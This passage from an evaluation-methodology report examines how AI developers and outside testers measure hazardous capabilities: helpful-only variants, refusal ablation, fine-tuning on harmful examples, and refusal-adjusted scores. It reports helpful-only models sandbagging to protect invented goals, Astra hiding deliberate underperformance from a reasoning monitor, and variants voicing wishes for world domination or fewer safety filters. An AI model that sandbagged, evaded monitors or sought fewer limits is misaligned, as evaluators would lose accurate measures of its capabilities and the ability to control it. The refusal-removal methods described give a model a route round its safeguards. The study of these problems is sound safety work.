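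This result probably matters little for ordinary knowledge tests, which give a model no reason to do badly. It matters more for agentic tests, in which the model reads files while pursuing a goal over many steps. If one of those files implies that a high score will lead to retraining or a restricted release, a variant like this one might deliberately underperform. Testers can reduce the risk by checking what the model will read during the task. They can also read its reasoning, since the Opus 4.5 variant stated its priorities openly. Anthropic's transcript check for Opus 4.6 relied on models being this open.

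Emergent misalignment mostly changes a model's behaviour without changing its test score. Jinx was the worst case. In response to eight open-ended questions, it suggested dangerous or criminal actions, expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes hallucinated instructions to ignore human laws. The Sonnet 4 variant gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could assist users better. The ablated Qwen model also showed some misalignment. None of this would stop a model from answering a chemistry question, although a model that hallucinates instructions might lose track of a long task.

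Misalignment is more of a concern for the people running the test. A cyber evaluation gives the model tools and a target, and the researchers note that a preference for fewer limitations could be very dangerous in a highly capable model. The test environment has to confine a variant that may be less inclined than the released model to stay within bounds.

OpenAI found the same fault in one of its own variants. It measures misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having a second model judge what percentage of the answers are misaligned. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7 percent before any further fine-tuning, and attributes this to the helpful-only training. Fine-tuning the model on certain benign datasets written by humans, or on synthetic examples of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring),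 raised the score to as much as three times that level, about 21 percent, while its answers remained coherent.

This seems to conflict with the benign-data control, in which harmless training did no serious damage. The results probably differ because the researchers in the helpful-only study mainly fine-tuned HHH models, whereas OpenAI started from a model that was already slightly misaligned, and benign training amplified that misalignment. OpenAI's researchers did not establish whether this effect is specific to their model.

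The result matters for elicitation because testers often fine-tune a variant further, for example to improve its tool use. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently change a helpful-only model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the skill being trained. Testers should therefore repeat their checks for refusals and sandbagging after any further training. The training method may also matter. When OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or insecure code, the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version.

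Jinx and the Sonnet 4.5 variant often disavowed their harmful answers as inappropriate if the user asked about them afterwards. This doesn't affect a test that scores a single answer, but it could lower a score in red teaming or an uplift trial, where a person works with the model over many turns. If the person questions an earlier answer and the model disavows it, the model may be less useful for the rest of the session. This would probably happen less often in normal work, because the researchers prompted the disavowals by asking about the answers.

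The regret also suggests that the training changed what the models do without changing much else about them. A variant might therefore comply while something internal lowers the quality of its answers. The researchers looked for strong negative emotions that didn't show in the text, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In their Qwen3-30B-A3B models, probes for states such as guilt and desperation were more active during harmful answers than benign ones, but still generally less active than probes for positive states such as calm. This is modest evidence that the models were not hiding strong distress, but it can't establish whether they answered as well as they could.

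The study also found several other faults. The last column below is inference, not a result of the study:

| Fault | Models affected | Likely effect on a hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt says to refuse | Most of the existing variants | None, since the tester wants compliance |
| Validating users' delusions | Jinx, the ablated Qwen model, and the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 variants | Could lower scores in work with human experts, if the model goes along with their mistakes |
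| Strongly pro-government answers on topics sensitive in China | Jinx and the ablated Qwen model | None on weapons tests; could distort tests of political persuasion |
| Little sympathy for users in distress | Many helpful-only models | Could lower scores on manipulation tests that depend on building trust |

The tendency to validate delusions may be related to the overoptimism that experts noticed in the Mythos 5.1 variant. A model that has learned never to refuse a user may also have become worse at telling users that an idea won't work, which is a large part of a good scientific adviser's job. That would lower the model's measured capability, and counting refusals would not reveal the loss.

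### Training a character instead of only removing refusals

The researchers argue that better training can fix many of these faults. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and trained models to follow it. They wanted to give the model a consistent character that complies by design, whereas the simple training had only taught it to stop refusing.

They tried two versions of this. One added conversations about the constitution to the anti-refusal and mathematics data, with a judge model rewarding answers that fit the constitution. The other also had a stage in which the model trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

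The constitutional models still complied with harmful requests at a high rate and improved on the simple anti-refusal models in most other ways. They were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also gave fewer censored answers. The models trained with synthetic documents very rarely expressed regret, and usually said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about what they had written.

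The researchers also tested whether the training had only hidden the misalignment until something triggered it. They first gave the models harmful requests, then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. The synthetic-document models became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests but remained far better aligned than the other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

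These results undercut the claim that a helpful-only variant must be a distorted copy of the released model. They also support having the developer train the variant, because character training takes more data and effort than simple refusal removal, and a developer that already uses character training on its released models has most of what it needs.

But the repair worsened sandbagging, the fault that matters most for measurement. The models trained on synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than the HHH models and the other helpful-only models, with or without an explicit goal. In their reasoning, they described how doing well at the arithmetic would interfere with the goal. Even when they were assigned no goal, they occasionally underperformed after inventing one, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of some ability. One possible reason is that a model with a stronger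 sense of what it is has more to protect, but the study does not establish this.

The version without synthetic documents is therefore probably the better choice for hazard testing. Its character is less consistent, but a tester can tolerate a model that describes itself inconsistently much more easily than one that invents a reason to fail. A developer choosing a variant for other work, such as helping to train new models, might reasonably weigh these flaws differently.

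The constitutional models also tended to validate users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and some described themselves as HHH models when asked. Without a reasoning step before answering, they showed more misalignment and other faults. The researchers had to specify individual behaviours, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals, because these did not follow from a general description of a helpful-only model. A developer that wants a variant to try its best on every test would probably also have to train for that explicitly.

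The study's main findings all concern behaviour, so they do not show how much ability a variant gains or loses relative to the released model. A developer could estimate this by giving both models difficult but harmless tasks in the same field, such as ordinary virology questions that neither refuses. If the released model solved 70 percent and the variant 63 percent, the variant's training would have reduced its measured ability by about a tenth, and the developer could allow for a similar loss on the hazardous tasks. Matching scores would support the same-run argument much better than a description of the training.

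### What developers disclose about the training

The same-run argument is about what a developer can do, but outsiders usually can't confirm what it did. Emergent misalignment varied drastically among the existing helpful-only models. Even with access to three of Anthropic's variants, the researchers could not find out why, because the training methods are not public. The descriptions in Anthropic's system cards are too vague to explain the differences.

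The training details would be useful, since apparently small choices affected the study's results. Anti-refusal examples from different sources caused different amounts of misalignment, and the starting point and the use of synthetic documents also mattered. Two developers could both report a score for a "helpful-only" model when one had tested a variant that tried its best and the other a variant that sometimes held back.

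Developers have good reasons to keep some training details private. A full account of how to train a frontier model to comply with any request would help people who want to misuse open-weight models. But a developer could disclose much of what a reader needs without giving instructions. It could report whether the variant started from a pretrained or a finished model, its refusal rate on each hazard test, the results of a sandbagging test, and how it compared with the released model on harmless tasks.

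## The case for removing refusals after training

An outsider who doubts a developer's helpful-only score can do little to check it, because the developer keeps both the variant and the details of its training private. Refusal removal avoids this problem when a model's weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can suppress the finished HHH model's refusals and run a hazard test on the result. If two groups get different scores, they can compare their methods and try again.

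One outside group can also remove refusals from every open-weight model the same way, so a comparison doesn't depend on how each developer built its variant. Outsiders can also test models whose developers never published a score without refusals. Such scores were commonly missing in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the disclosures of three major open-weight developers. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Alibaba reported a brief one on topics such as crime, fraud and privacy. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to get past its model's safeguards in these tests.

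A refusal-removed model also starts with everything the released model learned. A developer's helpful-only variant may come from an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic's did in the CB-1 tests of Mythos 5.1, so it may lack some of the later training. With a refusal-removed model, the tester can run the original and edited versions on the same harmless tasks to see how much the removal reduced performance.

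For an open-weight model, the refusal-removed version is close to what a misuser would have, because misusers can remove refusals with the same published methods that testers use. A developer's helpful-only variant is a less direct guide to the risk of misuse, because the developer trains it with data and reward signals that misusers lack.

Outsiders cannot remove refusals from a closed model because they don't have its weights. If the developer removes the refusals, outsiders would find the result as hard to check as any other private variant. The case for removal is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and even there it depends on whether removal eliminates refusals without reducing the model's abilities.

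### How removal can spare or damage ability

One of the two main types of method for removing refusals is fine-tuning on compliant answers to harmful requests. A short round of training changes the weights only slightly, so most of what the model learned in pretraining should survive. But the model learns from everything in the examples, including their length, tone and level of detail, so short or vague answers may make it briefer or vaguer on every subject. Good examples can teach the model to answer better, and the method then starts to resemble training on the hazardous task itself.

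The other family is refusal ablation, also called "abliteration". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 13 chat models and found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in them. A direction is a pattern of activity across many of a model's internal units. Adding the pattern made the models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusals. Ablation changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern.

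Ablation gives the model no example answers to imitate, so it should affect style less than fine-tuning does. It works best if refusal depends on one direction that the model uses for little else. The edit will damage ordinary answers if they rely on the same direction, and some refusals will survive if refusal depends on several directions. Young also describes evidence that later parts of a model can compensate for a removed component.

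Removing refusals may also leave a model that answers harmful requests but does so badly. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a set of weights, about 0.001 percent of the total or less, that models need for writing harmful answers but hardly use for anything else. When they disabled those weights and ablated refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The models' scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, with the largest drop on following instructions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then largely restored the harmful answers.

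Orgad and colleagues created this damage on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that released models have it. But it does show that a model can comply, do well on general benchmarks and still give poor answers to hazardous questions. A tester who relied on ablation alone would give such a model a low score, which an attacker could raise by fine-tuning.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025. The software removes safeguards from open-weight models and measures the results. In their announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the edited models "helpful-only". In this report's terms, these models are refusal-removed, because FAR.AI made them from finished HHH models.

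The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured how well each model could give accurate, usable answers to dangerous requests before and after its refusals were removed, and called the difference the safety gap.

A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts. The researchers knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They used a proxy instead:

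*effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on mild questions × compliance with dangerous requests*

This is the simple refusal formula with each part measured on a different test. The accuracy test used the mildly worded WMDP multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model's answer was whichever of the four letters it rated most probable as the start of its reply, so even a model about to refuse gave an answer. The compliance test used 1,111 newly written open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader judged whether the model complied.

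The table shows the results for Llama on biology. Each proxy score is the study's rounded accuracy figure multiplied by its rounded compliance figure. Answer quality is the score that another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave to replies to 100 harmless trivia questions. "Fine-tuned" here means fine-tuned on compliant answers to harmful requests.

| Llama model | Proxy: released | Proxy: ablated | Proxy: fine-tuned | Quality: released | Quality: ablated | Quality: fine-tuned |
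|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 405B | 0.03 | No usable version | 0.68 | 0.97 | – | 0.92 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This holds overall, but the gap after ablation is smaller for the 70B model (0.66) than for the 8B model (0.73), because the released 70B model already complied with 18 percent of the dangerous biology requests.

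Greater knowledge explains only part of the growth. Removing refusals also worked more completely on larger models. After ablation, the 1B model complied with 67 percent of the biology requests and the 8B model with 98 percent. The proxy almost doubled between those two sizes, more because of the rise in compliance than the rise in accuracy.

In the Qwen family, the gap between the released and ablated models grew with size mostly because the larger released models refused more. Before ablation, the 0.5B and 1.5B models complied with about three quarters of the dangerous biology requests, while the 32B and 72B models complied with about a fifth. The gap rose from about 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.65 at 32B and 72B. The score after ablation is therefore a better guide to danger than the size of the gap, and it rose with model size in both families.

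The researchers acknowledge that their proxy would overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on mild ones. This seems likely, since writing a correct protocol or a working attack is harder than picking from four options.

### Answer quality and two failures

Ablation preserved answer quality better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on the trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses for larger models. The ablated Llama models stayed within two points of the originals. Among the Qwen models, the ablated 1.5B model lost five points and the larger ones lost almost nothing.

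After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 8B Llama model still got 73 percent on the biology questions, as before, but its answer quality fell from 0.93 to 0.70. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that removing refusals had not harmed the model. If the same proportional loss applied to dangerous questions, the fine-tuned model's proxy score of 0.53 would drop to about 0.40, a little over half the ablated model's score. Trivia is a poor stand-in for technical work, so this is only a rough illustration.

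The researchers also fine-tuned some models on harmless data to see what happens when an ordinary customer adapts a model. Compliance with dangerous requests often rose sharply as a side effect. In the 32B and 72B Qwen models, the longer of these runs also lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by eight and nine points. So fine-tuning can reduce even multiple-choice accuracy, although the runs on harmful examples mostly did not.

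Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, because the method could not find a direction that affected refusals without also disturbing the model's answers to harmless requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered this model's compliance on biology from 74 to 51 percent and its accuracy from 51 to 45 percent. The loss hardly matters in practice, since the released model seldom refused, but it shows that trying to remove refusals can lower the score it was meant to raise.

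The failure to ablate the 405B Llama model is more important. The model was too large for the toolkit to edit on the researchers' hardware, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy with separate code. The fine-tuned copy worked fairly well, complying with 80 percent of the dangerous biology requests and losing five points of answer quality, but they could not produce a good ablated version. Outsiders may therefore struggle most with the largest models, which often have the most dangerous knowledge. A well-funded evaluator could probably overcome the hardware limit but would still have to show that the edited model worked properly.

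### Newer models and incomplete removal

In November 2026, Young published a larger set of measurements on more recent models. Young used five pairs of models, one older and one newer in each pair, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with about 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Several automated methods of editing weights, most of them forms of refusal ablation, produced 42 variants. Young compared each variant with its original on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding.

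The average change in capability ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. A single benchmark score has a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise. These results support the claim that careful editing mostly preserves general ability.

Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. One edited OLMo model lost 13.2 points on a test of short programming problems. Young also ran an adjusted version of one method as a separate check, and on a 31B Gemma model it cut refusals by about 20 points more than the standard version. It also lowered the model's average capability by 21.4 points and its score on one coding test by 53 points. A tester who picks the version that refuses least could end up with a badly damaged model.

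The edited models also still refused often. An automated judge classified 80 percent of the original models' replies to 972 harmful requests as refusals, and 32 percent of the edited models' replies. A 32 percent refusal rate is well above the "negligible" rate that OpenAI's framework calls for. Young examined eight edited versions that other people had already made public. Four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model, with average capability within a point of it. An evaluator who relies on its own refusal-removed model can therefore underestimate what a determined misuser could obtain.

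Incomplete removal also complicates comparisons between models, which are one of the method's main attractions. Young tested a claim that newer models resist ablation more than older ones and found no uniform pattern. In the OLMo pair, the two original models refused at similar rates, but after ablation the newer model's refusal rate was about 37 points higher than the older one's. If both could solve 70 percent of the tasks in a hazard test and refusals fell evenly across the tasks, the newer model would score about 26 points lower despite equal ability.

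Results also vary between runs. When Young repeated the search for an edit on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. So an outsider can repeat someone else's procedure and still get a noticeably different model. Testers can deal with this by making several edited versions and reporting the refusal rate and harmless-task scores for each. They also need a reliable way to count refusals, because keyword counts, a common shortcut, differed from the judge's by an average of seven points per model.

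Safety training can also make a model resist ablation. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of a 1.7B model with different safety measures built into pretraining. Versions trained with several measures together kept most of their refusals after ablation, while the ordinary version lost many. Ablation also failed to reduce refusals in Qwen3, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba. The study used only 50 harmful requests per model and did not measure capability, but it suggests that testers can't rely on a method tuned on older models to work on new ones. Testers can at least see the surviving refusals, so they know that the score is too low.

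In some areas, there may be few refusals to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks published in November, tested three leading open-weight models, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across 1,290 task phases, GLM never refused, and the other two refused five and ten times. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability. On these tasks, the released open models are already close to versions without refusals, so editing them would mainly risk damaging them. This may not hold for biology or chemistry.

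### What multiple-choice accuracy can't show about agents

Much of the evidence that ablation doesn't damage a model's capabilities comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), for example, researchers ablated refusal in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, and in four of the six models it rose slightly. But each answer was a single letter, and the researchers cut off replies after four tokens (pieces of words). The test shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not whether they could still use it over a long piece of work.

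Damage from an edit can build up as a model writes. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) includes multi-step arithmetic problems in its tests because a small disturbance in an early step can carry through to a wrong final answer. The results fit this explanation. Ablation tools commonly limit damage by checking how much an edit changes the first token of the model's replies to harmless requests, but this measure had almost no correlation with capability loss in Young's models. A measure of change across whole answers correlated moderately with capability loss.

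Agentic tasks are longer still. If a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an edit raises the chance of failure at each step from 1 to 2 percent, the model's chance of finishing the task drops from about 61 to 36 percent. A typical multiple-choice test would be too noisy to detect a one-point change. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the loss would usually be smaller, but hazard tests of autonomous cyberattacks or simulated influence campaigns depend on this reliability over many steps.

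In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave 30 small security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and checking whether an attacker could reach it, to four released models and to versions of them edited by third parties. Each model worked with tools inside a closed test environment and attempted each task five times.

| Model | Released version, tasks solved | Edited version, tasks solved |
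|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

David and Gervais found no refusals in the 31B Gemma model's runs, so the Gemma results are weaker evidence that refusals hide ability than they appear. The edited Gemma models were also much better at ordinary coding tasks, where there was nothing to refuse, which shows that more than refusal had changed. The researchers warn that editing, compression or further training by a third party may alter a model in other ways, so comparing such a model with the original doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing refusals.

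The Llama result shows the opposite problem. The edited version broke down because it could not follow the format for calling tools. Tool failures ended 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the released version. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their own ablated copy of Llama 3.1 8B matched the original on accuracy and answer quality. The two edited models were different, so the comparison is loose, but good scores on short questions don't guarantee that a model can still work as an agent.

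The software around the model also affected the results. The edited 31B Gemma model succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts when the software rejected any badly formatted action, and in 10 of 50 when it repaired common errors. No Gemma model, edited or not, demonstrated a flaw or verified a fix, so the test can't measure how removing refusals affects the hardest work.

Ablation can break a model in a way that looks like a safety improvement. In the October 2026 study *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues gave five open-weight models tools for tasks in finance, healthcare, education and law, then asked them to do harmful things such as opening a patient's record without authorisation. Gemma 3 27B made an unsafe tool call in 13 percent of cases before ablation and in none afterwards, but the edited model had stopped calling tools altogether and was producing garbled text. The researchers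 call this "a capability collapse, not a safety gain".

In a hazard test, the same collapse would produce a score of zero with no refusals, as a tester would expect from a harmless model. A harmless task that required the same tools would expose the problem immediately.

The edits in this study were cruder than Young's. Only one of the five passed a standard check that an edit leaves replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged, whereas garbled replies were very rare among Young's edited models. Ablating Qwen3 14B raised its refusal rate on harmful chat requests from 78 to 94 percent. So the study is better evidence of what a poor edit can do than of what ablation usually does. Each request called for only one round of tool use, and the researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, so the study provides little evidence of how damage might build up over a long task.

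Gupta and colleagues also found that a model's refusals in chat do not reliably predict its refusals when it can use tools. When they gave the models tools and repeated requests the models had refused in chat, the models made an unsafe tool call in 10 to 52 percent of cases. A safety gap calculated from chat refusals, as in FAR.AI's proxy, could therefore be too large for agents, because the released model may already do some of what it refuses in chat.

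## The case for testing the released model and adjusting for refusals

A tester who uses a helpful-only variant or a refusal-removed model has to assume that it differs from the released model only in willingness to answer. The tester can avoid this assumption by running the hazard test on the released model and correcting the score for refusals, which also requires no second model. OpenAI does this for some tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it uses probes to detect refusals and counts each one as a success, and it calls the result a "conservative upper bound" on performance.

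### Deriving the bounds

Each task in a test can end in one of three ways. The model solves a share *s* of the tasks, attempts and fails a share *f*, and refuses a share *r*, and these add up to 1. If the same model refused nothing, it would still solve the tasks in *s* and still fail the tasks in *f*. It would also solve some fraction *x* of the tasks it had refused:

*refusal-free score = s + x × r*

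*x* is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. The refusal-free score therefore lies between *s*, where every refusal counts as a failure, and *s + r*, where every refusal counts as a success.

In the earlier example, a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks but refuses 40. If it refuses tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't at the same rate, it scores 42 and the bounds are 42 and 82. If it refuses only tasks it could solve, the bounds are 30 and 70. If it refuses the 30 it would have failed plus 10 others, the bounds are 60 and 100. The true figure of 70 is within the bounds each time, but the tester sees only *s* and *r* and can't tell where between them it lies.

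SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, often leaves out the refused tasks instead and reports *s / (1 − r)*, which is the first section's refusal formula solved for capability. This estimate always falls between the two bounds, and it is correct if the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others. In the three cases above, it is 70, 50 and 100.

The bounds assume that the tester detects every refusal and that nothing else lowers the score. If the detector misses a refusal, the task is counted in *f* and the upper bound is too low. A false alarm does less harm, since it only raises the upper bound.

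Even when both assumptions hold, *s + r* is not the capability ceiling, because better elicitation could turn some of the failures in *f* into successes. OpenAI's "upper bound" is a bound only on the effect of refusals.

### What the adjustment did to Astra's scores

OpenAI applies the adjustment to the four biology tests it uses for its High threshold. The table's last column is calculated from OpenAI's two scores.

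| Test | Threshold | Raw score (*s*) | Adjusted score (*s + r*) | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 multiple-choice questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% |
| Published lab protocols, 108 open-ended questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% |
| Tacit lab knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% |
| Unpublished lab protocols, 156 open-ended questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% |

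For three of the four tests, refusals do not change the result. Astra's raw score exceeds the threshold on two of them, and its score on published protocols stays below the threshold even if every refusal counts as a success. A helpful-only variant would have added little on these three tests, provided the detector worked.

The tacit-knowledge test is the exception. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or gave a safe completion on 16. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have had to get 10 of those 16 right, or 62.5 percent. It got 86 percent of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI counts this test as above the threshold, bringing the total to three out of four, and treats Astra as having High capability as a precaution.

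SecureBio's own run is a rough check on the virology result. A pre-release copy of Astra scored 57.8 percent on SecureBio's virology test with refusals excluded, which is within OpenAI's bounds.

For its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI reports scores from a helpful-only variant instead of adjusting for refusals, because it has deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of the relevant areas. The adjustment would also suit these tests poorly. In most of them, the model predicts laboratory measurements and is scored on how closely its predictions match. Counting a refusal as a success would mean awarding a perfect match, which would not measure the model's ability. OpenAI describes no refusal adjustment for cybersecurity, but Astra reached the Critical level there anyway.

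### Comparisons with earlier models

The adjusted score goes up when a model refuses more, even if its knowledge is the same. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent raw and 83.8 percent adjusted, according to OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models. Astra's raw score was slightly lower, but its adjusted score was six points higher because it refused or partly answered about 27 percent of the questions, compared with about 19 percent for GPT-5.4. Neither the raw nor the adjusted scores are enough to tell which model knows more. OpenAI also had to explain that GPT-5.4 looked weak in one of its charts only because that chart used the raw score.

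The unpublished-protocols test has the same problem. OpenAI reported 48.0 percent for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, without specifying whether it had adjusted the figure. Astra's raw score is nearly identical, at 48.44 percent, while its adjusted score is 15 points higher. OpenAI attributes such jumps mostly to its safety training rather than new ability, which is probably right, since the raw scores barely moved. But this explanation means that OpenAI is somewhat sceptical of the upper bound when it rises, and how cautious the method is depends on how willing the developer is to act on that bound.

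### Safe completions

Refusals were easier to count when models either answered or declined. OpenAI changed this with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A seriously unsafe reply gets a reward of zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. The model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the safety policy allows, which often means a general explanation without the operational detail.

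To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two models in the same way, except that one learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tested both on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe replies scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts of all kinds, the gain was more than a full point. An outright refusal scores 1 and a partial answer scores 3, so a gain of that size suggests that the safe-completion model gave replies with some substance to many prompts that the other model would have flatly refused.

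Yuan and colleagues did not run hazard tests, so the effect on capability scores is an inference. But hazard tests measure whether a model gives the details that a safe completion leaves out. If a model is asked why an experiment failed and lists the usual causes but not the specific fix, a refusal detector might not flag the reply. The task would then count as an ordinary failure, and *s + r* would no longer be an upper bound.

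OpenAI accounts for this on the tacit-knowledge test, where it counts safe completions as successes along with refusals. Safe completions should be fairly easy to detect there, because a multiple-choice reply that picks no option is obviously incomplete. Open-ended answers are harder to sort, and OpenAI gives no error rate for its probes. Astra's adjusted score on published protocols is equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 108, and it would need 59 to pass the threshold. If the probes missed ten safe completions on questions that Astra could have answered, Astra would have passed the one test it failed. There is no evidence that this happened, but the margin is small enough that the error rate matters.

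A tester can look for these partial answers directly. In its tests of safeguards, SecureBio uses a panel of models to judge whether a reply answers the question in substance, and counts "soft" refusals as well as full ones. Doing the same in a hazard test would make the upper bound more reliable but widen the interval.

Refusals can also contain correct answers. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model often stated that it couldn't help with a protein-design task, then suggested a harmless alternative that met many of the criteria for the original. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned credit. Such a task can count towards both *s* and *r*, so adding them counts it twice. The tester should instead use the share of tasks that the model solved or refused, counting each task once. SecureBio's corrected scores leave out every run with a refusal statement,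 which discards evidence of ability.

### Sandbagging

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer has not refused, so the adjustment does not correct for it. OpenAI instructed models to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. If there were no refusals, the lower and upper bounds would both be 68.9 percent, so the interval would have zero width and still miss the true figure by almost 16 points.

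Testers can try to catch sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning, but Astra can hide its sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Astra did this when instructed to, and there is no sign that it sandbagged on the biology tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that tell the model to evade. Using a second model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, since the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged.

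### When the interval is too wide

The bounds are conclusive only if the threshold lies outside them. This becomes less likely as *r* grows, and in the worst case the interval covers the whole scale.

SecureBio encountered this case when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that asks the model to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools used by DNA synthesis companies. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version intended for release refused the task even with the classifiers off, so the bounds on its score were 0 and 100 percent. The "railfree" version, SecureBio's name for a helpful-only variant, set a new record on the same task by reliably finding a known but impractical way past one commercial tool. Adjusting the released model's score for refusals could not have revealed this result.

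Leaving refusals out of the score doesn't help when a model refuses most of the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, yet on the few questions it did answer, it outscored GPT-5.5, which refused only 0.1 percent of the test. Opus 4 may have answered the easier questions. SecureBio's chart marks such scores with a warning.

Refusals are also becoming more common, partly by design. OpenAI's own evaluation rated 99.8 percent of Astra's replies to the most severe biology requests as safe, up from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused notably more than earlier models on some of the High-threshold tests. As safety training improves, evaluators can infer less about a model's ability from the released version's score.

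### What the method has in its favour

Testing the released model guarantees that the score belongs to the model people will use. A helpful-only variant may be weaker in some respects. For example, in one of Astra's Critical tests, which involved predicting how small changes affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only variant scored 0.35. The variant did better on two other tests, scoring 0.45 to Astra's 0.42 on how coronaviruses enter cells and leading by a modest margin on predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. None of these scores came near its threshold. OpenAI used the higher score on the protein test, which is sensible when both measurements are imperfect.

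The method also avoids creating a model that would be dangerous if someone stole it. A developer might still want such a variant for other research, but wouldn't have to build one for every release.

Counting refusals as successes also improves developers' incentives. If a developer reports only the raw score, it can bring a model below a threshold by training it to refuse more. With the adjustment, a question that the model used to answer correctly and now refuses moves from *s* to *r*, and the total stays the same. A question it used to fail and now refuses raises the total. The developer therefore can't lower its adjusted score by adding refusals that the detector catches. It could still lower the score, even unintentionally, by replacing those refusals with safe completions that the detector misses.

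Because of this caution, a model with no dangerous ability could cross a threshold just by refusing a lot. The developer would then have to apply safeguards the model doesn't need or justify disregarding the score. Building a helpful-only variant for that one test might take less effort than either.

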